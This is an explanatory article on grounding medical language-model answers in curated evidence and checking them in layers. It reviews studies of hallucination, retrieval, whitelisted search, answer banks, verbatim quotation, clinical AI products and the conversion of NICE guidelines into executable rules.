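# Grounding language model answers in curated evidence and checking them in layers, in medicine and other high-stakes fields

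## What grounding and layered verification mean

Grounding and layered verification make a language model's answers safer to act on in medicine and other fields where a mistake can injure someone. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it answers a question by writing a likely continuation. Grounding makes that answer depend on specific evidence outside the model, such as a clinical guideline, and lets a reader trace the answer back to that evidence. Layered verification runs several checks in sequence on the answer or the material behind it, each meant to catch errors that the others miss.

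Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *First, do NOHARM* that 66% of American physicians use language models. Some use general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build for use across many fields. Others use clinical AI tools, which are products built on a language model and sold for medical use, usually with a search of medical sources. In both cases, what matters to the patient is whether harmful errors become rarer, and a product can provide citations and score well on tests without reducing harm.

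### Why a fluent answer can be false

On its own, a language model predicts plausible continuations, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains. It does not look facts up, so a plausible continuation may or may not be true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund, and the last answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer.

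This is usually called hallucination, which means that a model presents as fact a statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence supplied to it. These are different faults, and studies often count only one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study plausible falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, and note that a common alternative definition covers any text without a basis in the training data or the prompt.

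Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods to two stages of a model's making. In the first, training fits the model to a mass of text. Suppose someone used the resulting model as a judge, sorting candidate statements into valid and erroneous according to how probable the model makes them. The theorem is that

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{judge's misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

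where $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to plausible wrong ones and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter here. So wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model must also generate errors. Spelling follows patterns, and the judge rarely slips. A birthday follows none, and for each correct date there are 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the freshly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text itself contains no mistakes. Capitals of countries, which the text repeats endlessly, give little trouble. By the same reasoning (this is an inference, not one of their results) the standard dose of a common drug should be safer ground than the adjusted dose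 of a rare one.

Later training removes many such errors, but most tests encourage guessing. They award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, which is a system's refusal to answer when its evidence or confidence is too weak. A guess can therefore raise a score but never lower it. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although over three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors. If a test deducted $L$ points for a wrong answer, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $L/(1+L)$, so a penalty of three points would call for 75% confidence. Human ratings also encourage guessing. People who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according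 to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

### Retrieval, step by step

Besides these gaps, a model's knowledge goes out of date once training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems by searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model to answer from. According to *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Lewis and colleagues proposed RAG in 2020 for general question answering. Medical systems use much the same steps.

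A program first splits the documents into passages. Their length is a compromise, since long passages bring in irrelevant text and short ones lose context. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes letting neighbouring passages overlap by a quarter of their length. Where the cuts fall can matter a good deal. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) split medical textbooks along section boundaries and never in mid-sentence. In its preliminary tests, cutting at a fixed length instead gave about the same results as no retrieval.

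Next, a second model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The program then compares the question's vector $q$ with each passage's vector $p$, commonly by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) the five passages with the highest scores go to the model along with the question. The best-performing set-up in *ECG-LLM* (2025), a study of questions about heart tracings, is a little more elaborate: it fetches twenty passages, and a further model then reads each one together with the question and keeps the best five. The language model writes its answer from those.

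These calculations measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it answers it. A paragraph on the ordinary dose of a drug resembles almost any question about that drug's dose. A language model can also still make things up when it is given passages to work from, and the 2025 analysis of hallucination by Kalai and colleagues covers models with search and retrieval too.

### Three places to check

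People can check the source, an intermediate form of the source, or the finished answer. The example below uses an invented drug, doses and guideline to show how these checks differ.

A doctor asks what dose of ostravacin, an antibiotic, to give a 78-year-old woman whose kidneys clear 25 millilitres of blood a minute, roughly a quarter of the normal rate. The hospital's guideline sets 500 mg twice a day for adults and 250 mg twice a day when clearance is below 30, with a blood potassium test on day three. The doctor does not mention that the woman also takes a heart drug that is dangerous in combination with ostravacin.

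The guideline belongs to a curated source, a collection that people selected and keep up to date. A committee of pharmacists reads the page before anyone asks a question. They can notice that the manufacturer has lowered the dose since the page was written, or that the page doesn't cover patients on dialysis. But they know nothing about this woman, and if they review the page every two years, a warning issued last month will not be on it.

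The pharmacists have also rewritten the page as a rule: if clearance is below 30, give 250 mg every twelve hours and test potassium on day three. This rule is a checked intermediate representation, a form of the evidence between source and answer that people can inspect and correct before use. Other examples are a bank of approved answers and a graph of facts linking drugs to conditions and doses. An executable guideline is a whole clinical guideline rewritten as rules that a computer applies the same way every time. Comparing the rule with the page catches slips in the rewriting, such as "below 20" in place of "below 30", which would give this patient the full dose. It does not catch a mistake in the page itself, which the rule would then carry into every answer.

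After the model writes its reply, a verifier checks it. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer, or a single claim in it, is supported or correct. A claim is the smallest statement that can be checked by itself, which some papers call an "atomic fact". If the reply says "Give 500 mg twice a day", a good verifier flags the conflict with the rule. A verifier's quality depends above all on its sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags. A verifier that flags eight wrong doses out of ten has a sensitivity of 80%. If the reply gives the right dose but leaves out the potassium test, every claim in it is supported, so a verifier that checks claims one by one will flag nothing unless it also has a list of what the answer should contain.

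A worse failure can occur between the stages. Say the splitting program put the adult dose in one passage and the kidney adjustment in the next, and the search returned only the first. The model answers "500 mg twice a day" and cites the passage, which does give that dose. A verifier that compares the answer only with the retrieved passage will accept it, while one that checks it against the full dosing rule will not. A system advertised as having "verification" may use either kind of verifier.

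In the health-care pipeline that Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, the system searches trusted documents, the model attaches a citation to every claim, and a clinician reviews the output before acting on it. They also warn that smooth prose can lead a clinician giving final sign-off on an AI-drafted note to miss a left-right mix-up or grams written for milligrams. The tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong is called automation bias. In the invented case, only the doctor or a system connected to the patient's record could notice the heart drug.

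### Commission, omission and severity

The full dose is an error of commission, which means recommending something inappropriate. The missing potassium test is an error of omission, which means leaving out something the patient needs. The World Health Organization's 2009 *International Classification for Patient Safety* illustrates the distinction with bowel cancer screening. Where screening relies on regular tests for hidden blood, going straight to a colonoscopy without one is an error of commission, and failing to arrange the test is an error of omission. The classification also grades harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Harm is severe if the patient needs life-saving or major surgical or medical treatment, has a shorter life expectancy, or suffers major lasting damage.

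Wu and colleagues applied these ideas to AI advice. Three physicians rated each action that an answer might recommend from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a commission. Errors are worse the further the rating is from the middle, and they count as severe when all three physicians agree on a rating of 1 or 9. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the urine test would be an omission, and prescribing opioids would be a commission. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors they found.

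Some of the most careful counts of how often the two kinds occur come from a related task, summarising consultations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which a model wrote a total of 450 clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. The experiments varied the instructions and the workflow. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

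| | Sentences examined | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the counts are easier to compare. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes, and nearly two major omissions for every three notes.

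There are several reasons to read these figures with care. The study tested only one model, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that is now several generations old. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the starting instructions came from the company's own product. The totals also combine results from instructions that worked and instructions that failed. Across one series of four experiments, rewording alone reduced major omissions from 61 to none. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, which puts this study's rate at the very bottom. Such rates depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers count. The lean towards omission also appears in newer models, though. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores harm from omission and commission separately, found that average omission scores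 were higher than commission scores in all six models it tested, including GPT-5.2.

One of the 18 experiments tested an intermediate form. The model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 when the model wrote the note directly. No clinician corrected the list before the model used it. An extra step like this can introduce more errors, and any protection an intermediate form offers has to come from checking it.

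### Cited, supported, true, and right for this patient

That study counted a statement as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. If a patient gave the wrong dose of her own tablets, a note that repeated it would count as correct. This is reasonable for note-taking, but it shows that whether a statement counts as correct can depend on which property is measured.

A statement can have four distinct properties. It is *cited* if a reference stands next to it, which a computer can confirm instantly. It is *supported* if the reference bears it out, and checking this means comparing the two texts. It is *true* if it matches the facts, and a supported statement can still be false because its source is wrong or out of date. Whether it is *right for this patient* depends on facts about her that may not appear in the question. "The adult dose of ostravacin is 500 mg twice a day" can be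 cited, supported and true, but still wrong for a woman with failing kidneys. The 250 mg dose passes every check against the hospital's guideline, but her heart drug makes it dangerous. The later properties don't require the earlier ones, since a model can give correct advice without a citation.

People who build and study these systems disagree about where to focus effort. Some want to check the source, or a human-corrected version of it, and restrict the model to it. Others rely on checking the answer claim by claim, more than once. Still others expect stronger general-purpose models to make many of these safeguards unnecessary, and some would judge any such system only by what happens to patients.

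## The case for answering only from human-checked sources

Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, an edited medical reference that doctors have used for more than 30 years. According to the company's March 2026 brochure, *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, practising specialists write UpToDate's 10,000 topics, other experts review them, and editors revise them as new studies appear. The company has built an AI tool that answers only from this text. The argument for this is that experts check the text once, and every answer draws on that checked text. A doctor can trace each answer to the topic behind it. When the evidence changes, an editor rewrites the topic, and later answers reflect the change without anyone retraining the model.

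Wolters Kluwer prefers models to work from edited text, in which experts have already weighed the wider literature, rather than from the research itself. Bond (2026), who directs the company's clinical content strategy, explains why in *Grounding Clinical AI in Evidence*. A single study can reflect its author's bias or hidden business ties, and newer data can overtake it. A model that summarises such a study without mentioning the papers that challenge it may give bad advice while citing an authoritative source.

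The case for answering only from human-checked sources depends heavily on the idea that an answer inherits the vetting of its sources. Experts have read the source topic, but the doctor is the first person to read the sentence the model writes from it. The designs below are ordered from loosest to strictest and differ mainly in how much freedom the model has in turning the source into an answer.

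### Searching only approved sites

The simplest design restricts an ordinary web search to a list of trusted sites. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this with three products from Perplexity, a company whose assistant searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. They used 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, half factual and half about cases. Each product answered every question four times using the whole web and four times with the search restricted to the academy's site and the site of its journals. The researchers also put the questions to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool that searches the biomedical literature. Two neurologists marked all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written them,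 and a third settled their disagreements.

The restriction, a change to one setting, raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% in the basic product, and from 80% to 88% and 81% to 89% in the two stronger ones. OpenEvidence scored 82%. The restriction did much less to reduce "wrong" answers, the category that contains harmful or misleading advice. In the basic product, their share fell by about a third, from 12% on the open web. It barely changed in the two stronger products, so nearly all of their improvement came from incomplete or slightly faulty answers becoming correct.

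The test also suited the method because the approved sites publish the guidelines on which the questions were based. Hospital doctors ask a wider range of questions, and someone would have to choose a list of approved sites for each field. Even with a good list, the model can pick the wrong page, since a journal's site holds single studies as well as guidelines, and old papers as well as new ones.

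### Retrieving from a guideline

Using one guideline instead of a list of sites removes most of that choice. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 50 questions with and without the German guideline on mouth cancer. It is an "S3" guideline, the label for Germany's most rigorous method, and 24 medical societies and organisations helped write it. A program searched its 156 pages by meaning and by keyword and gave the model the best five passages.

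The team had planned to rely on human raters who did not know which answers came from retrieval, but three surgeons could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline, even after a program had removed the citations. The main results therefore come from an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which was given the question, the answer and a reference answer taken from the guideline. It flagged a hallucination when an answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or made up specifics.

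| Model | Answers with a hallucination: alone | With guideline | Accuracy (1 to 5): alone | With guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |

Across the five models, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Most of that gain came from the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to distinguish from chance, but both already scored above 4 out of 5 and had little room to improve.

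Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, and shorter answers have fewer places for a mistake, but the fall in hallucinations remained after adjusting for length. Hallucinations also fell on 25 new questions (from 32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about another German guideline, on jawbone damage from certain drugs (from 40% to 4%).

The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Of the 50 questions, 39 asked for a fact from the guideline or for the grade of one of its recommendations, and only five described a patient. A model with the guideline can look up such a grade instead of having to recall it. The guideline also dates from March 2021, so the judge might count newer and better advice as a contradiction. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, compared with the judge's 36%. They also flagged 7.3% of the answers from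 a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues regard these earlier figures as not comparable. In the later round the surgeons' overall rate came close to the judge's, but by then they could recognise the retrieval answers. The drop is consistent across five models and three sets of questions, so retrieval very probably reduces such errors on questions of this kind. It is much less certain how common the errors were without retrieval, and the judge did not grade how much harm each one could do.

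When a model has access to the guideline but still answers wrongly, the search is often the cause. When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, the judge found no hallucinations and put accuracy at 4.96. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) looked at the causes more closely, using older models and two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6% and cut its share of wrong ones from 32.9% to 15.3%. Four models with retrieval gave 50 wrong answers in total, and the researchers traced 40 of these to the search. Some tables had become unreadable when the program converted the document, and the search mixed up passages on surgery to clear an artery with passages on placing a stent in it. Another eight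 wrong answers came from models misinterpreting a passage that contained the answer, such as one giving an age limit for an operation after a stroke.

Vollmer and colleagues expect the gain in accuracy to shrink as models improve. They think the lasting benefit is that a doctor can trace a recommendation to a particular version of a guideline. But this traceability was incomplete in their test, where their measure of whether citations matched the retrieved text ranged from 51% to 89% across models.

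### A bank of approved answers

A guideline is continuous prose, so a program has to find the paragraph that answers a question. With a bank of question-and-answer pairs, it instead compares the new question with approved questions and fetches their answers. Makino, She and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, built such a bank for atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm, from a scientific statement by the American Heart Association. For each new question, the program fetched the six most similar pairs. GPT-4 then had to combine them into one answer using only that material, or reply that it could not answer.

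Sixteen patients supplied the test questions. The comparison included a heart-rhythm specialist who could use the internet and GPT-4o without any source material, under a one-line instruction to act as a doctor giving advice. Five other specialists, who did not know where each answer came from, rated the answers to a sample of 20 questions, which gave about 100 ratings for each source. They judged that the bank's answers agreed with scientific consensus 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the specialist and 88% for GPT-4o. They saw a risk of at least moderate harm in 24% of ratings for the bank, 21% for the specialist and 9% for GPT-4o.

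This result is awkward for the case for curation, but the comparison was uneven. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, and the bank's answers were machine-translated from English into Japanese, while GPT-4o wrote in Japanese. The study tested each system only against the specialist and found no statistically significant difference in consensus or harm. Coverage may explain part of the pattern. On diet, the bank agreed with consensus most often (75%, against 60% for GPT-4o and 55% for the specialist), but on general lifestyle questions it agreed only 57% of the time, against 93% for the other two. Refusals would presumably score badly as well, and the ratings do not separate them from errors. Makino and colleagues still conclude that the bank suppressed hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with their finding of incorrect content in 29% of ratings for the bank and 12% for GPT-4o.

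Approval covered the question-and-answer pairs in the bank, but GPT-4 then combined six of them into a new text that no clinician had approved. A system could avoid this by returning a single approved answer unchanged, but it would then have a suitable answer for fewer questions. The pairs also need real checking. *HepDecide*, a prototype for chronic liver disease, trained its model on 4,104 "curated" question-and-answer pairs made from guideline documents. Only 132 of them name a source file, and no documentation was available of who wrote the pairs or of any clinical quality control.

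### Quoting word for word

If the danger is that the model rewords its sources, a stricter rule is to make it quote them. In the milder form of this rule, the model still writes its own sentences but puts an exact quotation after each claim, so that a doctor can quickly compare the two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 questions drawn from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All the models received the same retrieved sections. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases themselves, and their labels closely matched that model's judgments.

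Most models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Usually the problem was that the claim added a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, and quoted a passage that recommends the aspirin but gives no starting week. Less often, a model strengthened the source's recommendation or extended it to patients the source did not cover. Only two of about 7,000 quoted claims contradicted the source outright.

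Many of these extra details did have a basis in the guidelines. When the judge searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the model had often relied on the right evidence but quoted too little of it. A doctor who sees only the quotation cannot tell those claims from the 15% or so that still lacked full support. Most models improved when told explicitly to support every point of a claim, but a gap remained. The questions were also fairly easy for this purpose, because the researchers had a model write them from the guidelines.

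In the strict form of this design, the model writes nothing itself and only chooses which passage to show. UpToDate has offered a search of this kind. According to Stanford's Lane Library, a doctor types a question in ordinary language and the system retrieves the most relevant passages from UpToDate. These appear verbatim, highlighted in their original place, according to Wolters Kluwer's *As AI evolves, a trusted clinical solution partner is critical*. If the software copies correctly, the model cannot introduce invented statements.

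A model that only selects passages can still select the wrong ones or miss relevant ones. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applies strict quotation to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. For the test, people marked the passages that answered a set of questions. About 65% of the words that one small model trained for the task selected were in those passages, and it found about 45% of the words people had marked. These papers are not medical, and clinical text may be easier or harder to search. But in medicine, the words a model misses could be the ones that matter, such as the kidney adjustment in the example of the invented antibiotic ostravacin.

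### Refusing when nothing matches

A system that may answer only from its source must decline to answer when the source doesn't contain the answer. Bond regards this ability as an important marker of a safe tool, and compares it to the point in medical training when a doctor learns to say "I don't know". It is difficult to build because a similarity search always returns the closest passage, even if that passage doesn't answer the question. The designer can make the program refuse below a minimum similarity or let the model decide, as Makino and colleagues did. Suppose a doctor asks about ostravacin in pregnancy and the hospital's page covers only adults who aren't pregnant. The passage on the adult dose will score above any reasonable minimum, so the model has to detect that the page doesn't mention pregnancy.

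Refusals could be frequent, because guidelines leave many questions open. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, a study of anaesthesia for bone and joint surgery, matched 34 clinical questions to published guidance. Guidelines covered 22 of them, a review article covered seven, and five had no guideline. Large products have gaps too. UpToDate's AI tool launched in September 2025, and two months later HIT Consultant (2025) reported that Wolters Kluwer was adding about 3,000 drug topics from its separate drug reference. By the company's figures, drugs account for about 30% of doctors' questions. The harm from refusals depends partly on what doctors do next, since they still have a patient to treat and may turn to a tool with fewer safeguards.

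Publishers of edited references answer that their experts go well beyond formal guidelines by writing recommendations even where the evidence is unclear. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) relays OpenEvidence's view that formal reviews and guidelines cover only a small fraction of the questions that come up in practice. The company therefore searches the research literature directly and uses a model, instead of experts, for the appraisal that no expert panel has time to do.

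### What three products disclose

OpenEvidence had more than 690,000 verified American physicians as users in July 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. That month it introduced EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence behind an answer with a letter. The system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. An A means the best kind of study the question allows, such as randomised trials, or a current guideline with strong recommendations. B means moderate evidence, C means limited evidence such as expert opinion, and D means case reports or laboratory findings. U means the system could not assign a grade. The letters follow GRADE, a method used by the World Health Organization and most guideline panels, but a trained model does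 the grading instead of a panel.

The grade describes the papers, and a model can misreport an A-grade trial as easily as any other. Fierce Healthcare's account gives no figures on how often the grades match those of human reviewers. OpenEvidence also keeps its search method private. Mount Sinai's library guide, *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*, attributes the label "Highly Relevant" on a source to a "proprietary evidence retrieval algorithm". The references seem to be real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed no fabrications among 4,979 citations, but it did not test whether the papers supported the answers.

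OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the tool that Wolters Kluwer built on UpToDate, both write new answers that nobody reviews before the doctor reads them, but they draw on different sources. OpenEvidence uses peer-reviewed papers, which reviewers have judged fit to publish. Expert AI uses UpToDate's articles, whose authors have judged what a doctor should do about the published research. Quinnipiac University's library guide correctly says that experts review UpToDate's articles and nobody reviews OpenEvidence's answers, but this compares one product's articles with the other's answers.

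A Wolters Kluwer brochure outlines how Expert AI works. The system breaks a question into its core elements, identifies the UpToDate content it needs, judges that content's relevance and writes a response. More than 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions guide this process, and the company tests responses against tens of thousands of criteria from UpToDate's authors. The system also uses several language models and more than 30 "proprietary AI agents", but the brochure doesn't name the models or give an error rate. It reports that 99% of UpToDate subscribers would recommend the product to a colleague, but that figure comes from a September 2024 survey, a year before Expert AI came out.

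Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reported that the company went further at the launch, claiming that there is no chance of hallucination because Expert AI is closed to the wider web. The evidence above does not support that. Models that had a guideline in front of them still hallucinated in about 4% of answers in the German benchmark, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested regularly added details that their quotations did not contain. Closing off the web removes bad web pages as a cause of error, but it does not stop the model from adding details of its own.

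AMBOSS, a medical reference publisher with a similar tool called AI Mode, is more modest on this point. It limits the tool to its own reference, selected American guidelines and a drug database (AMBOSS, 2025), and has trained it to indicate when the available information is insufficient. AMBOSS concedes that AI Mode may still misinterpret information or overlook relevant details, especially on rare or very new topics. At the top of the same page, the company says that AI Mode belongs in medical care, but further down it says that the tool is for "medical research only" and not for diagnosis or treatment. According to AMBOSS's *AI Mode Clinical Care FAQs*, questions go to unnamed outside language models. The company tests the tool against internal benchmarks and has given outside researchers access to its model, and it now advertises a first place in the NOHARM study.

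### Keeping the source current

An edit to the source updates every later answer, but the answers go out of date if nobody makes the edit. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that experts began revising one cancer guideline used in German-speaking countries in February 2024 and that the new version came out in October 2025. The previous version dated from 2021. A system tied to that guideline would have kept giving the 2021 advice, with accurate citations, for about four years.

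Sources can also conflict. The collection that Zhang and colleagues used contains a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. When two such documents differ, a search may return only the older one. AMBOSS has trained AI Mode to point out differing recommendations, which helps if the search finds both. An editor can resolve the conflict in advance by merging the recommendations into one, but the doctor may then never learn that the sources differed.

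This work takes many people. UpToDate relies on 7,600 contributing experts and more than 50 staff physician editors, and few hospitals could match that for their own guidelines. Models might take over some of the work. The oncology study had two models propose updates to the 2021 text in August 2025, while the experts' drafts were still confidential, and compared the proposals with the published revision. If publishers adopt such drafts, experts will still have to check them, or the curated source would contain text that no human has vetted.

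## The case for turning guidelines into checked rules

In the designs described so far, the model or the doctor still has to work out what a guideline means for a particular patient. A model can quote both doses of ostravacin accurately and then apply the wrong one. With an executable guideline, an ordinary program works this out using rules written in advance. A language model reads the patient's record and picks out the facts the rules need, such as age or kidney clearance, and the program applies the rules to those facts.

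Turning a guideline into rules lets people check the decisions before any patient depends on them. The diagnostic part of a cancer guideline comes to a few dozen rules, and a clinician can read them all, whereas nobody can read in advance every answer a model might write. When the advice is wrong, an investigator can check whether the error came from the extracted facts or the rule that fired. The same rules can also be used to score an answer that a model has already written, or to find what it leaves out.

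### Why hand-written rules did not spread

The idea is decades old. By 2000 researchers had developed several formal languages for writing guidelines as logic, including the Arden Syntax, PROforma and GLIF. *Towards computerizing intensive care sedation guidelines* (2010) lists seven such formats as the most widespread. All of them required someone to read each recommendation, decide exactly which data would satisfy a phrase such as "unexplained weight loss", write the rule by hand, test it, and repeat the work for the next edition. Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, blame this effort for the limited use of rule-based AI in medicine. The 2010 paper also describes an early attempt to automate the translation, which searched for fixed patterns in the text and worked only on very structured documents.

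In Britain, the companies that make record software for family doctors each interpreted for themselves the guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on care in England and Wales. In November 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published slides setting out a plan for NICE to make its guidelines computable itself. The slides quote a 2016 report about TPP, one of the software companies, which said that faulty readings may have slightly overstated or understated some patients' risk of a heart attack or stroke.

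Scott, Heigl and colleagues (2023) describe the project behind this plan in *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge*. The project used a World Health Organization method for specifying a guideline's data and decision logic independently of any particular software product. The researchers found the method promising, but concluded that writing the computable version alongside the guideline raises methodological and cultural questions that need "suitable will and leadership".

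Language models can reduce the work of turning guidelines into rules by writing the first draft. In McCoy, a system built by Gemou and Lamprou, a model turns medical literature into rules, and a program combines these with a patient's data to reach a diagnosis. The human work then shifts from writing rules to checking them, and the approach depends on the quality of both the drafts and the checks.

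### One recommendation, from sentence to rule

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, tried this on NICE's guidance about diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in three steps. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, such as "weight loss" and "CT", by category. It then defines the relations the rules need, such as a patient *having* a symptom or a doctor *considering* a scan. Finally, it writes the rules from those terms and relations. Each step produces a list that an expert can correct before the next. The rules are written in answer set programming, a language in which each rule gives a conclusion and its conditions. A standard program called a solver works out what follows from the rules and a set of facts.

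NICE recommends that doctors consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of the following: constipation, diarrhoea, vomiting, nausea, abdominal pain, back pain or newly developed diabetes. Reviewers received the NICE sentence, the generated rule and a version of the rule in restricted English, which match up as follows.

| Part | NICE | Generated rule | Restricted English |
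|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider an urgent CT scan | `consider("CT", "urgent")` | Action: consider CT, urgent |
| Age | 60 and over | `age(X), X>=60` | age >= 60 |
| Main symptom | Weight loss | `have("weight loss")` | have weight loss |
| Other problems | Any of the seven | `1{have("diarrhoea"); …}7` | at least 1 and at most 7 of the list |

The rule starts with the advice, followed by the symbol `:-`, which means "if", and then the conditions, all of which must hold. The numbers around the braces mean that at least one and at most seven of the listed problems must be present, though the upper limit excludes nobody because the list has only seven.

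A reviewer has to decide whether the rule picks out the same patients as the guideline sentence and recommends the same thing for them. A rule with `X>60` instead of `X>=60` would miss everyone who is exactly 60. Gupta and colleagues made this mistake in the rule they wrote by hand for this recommendation and put into the model's instructions as a worked example. The rule the model generated has the right threshold.

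The comparison also depends on how much of the guideline the reviewer sees. The instructions contain a fuller version of the recommendation, which calls for the scan within two weeks and allows an urgent ultrasound where CT is unavailable. The sentence printed beside the generated rule omits both details, so a rule without them looks complete.

### What the clinicians found

The three steps produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently sorted the translations into five categories: correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or absent because the recommendation produced no rule. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.716 for each cancer, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

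On average, they judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct. When the model wrote the rules in a single step, the figure was 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain, but it left more recommendations without a rule. The pancreatic cancer rules were better, but all six worked examples in the instructions came from the pancreatic guidance, including the CT recommendation above, so lung cancer is the fairer test.

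The most common fault was a missing detail in an otherwise sensible rule. One rule called for surveillance without saying that it was for pancreatic cancer, and others omitted the word "urgent". The clinicians classed such rules as incomplete but "still clinically effective", which seems generous when the missing word determines how soon a patient with suspected cancer is scanned. Invented content was rare. The only case in the pancreatic rules was a specialised pancreatic CT in place of the ordinary CT in the guideline. The model also repeatedly failed to express that a scan should come before doctors drain the bile duct. Some guideline statements do not fit the rule format at all, such as NICE's advice that every regional cancer alliance should have a system for rapid access to a certain scan.

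Omissions are therefore the most common error in generated rules, as they were in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. Little more than half of the lung cancer translations were correct, so expert review is essential, and Gupta and colleagues consider it necessary for any safe use. They did not measure how long review takes compared with writing the rules by hand, so it is still unproven that model-written drafts solve the problem of scale.

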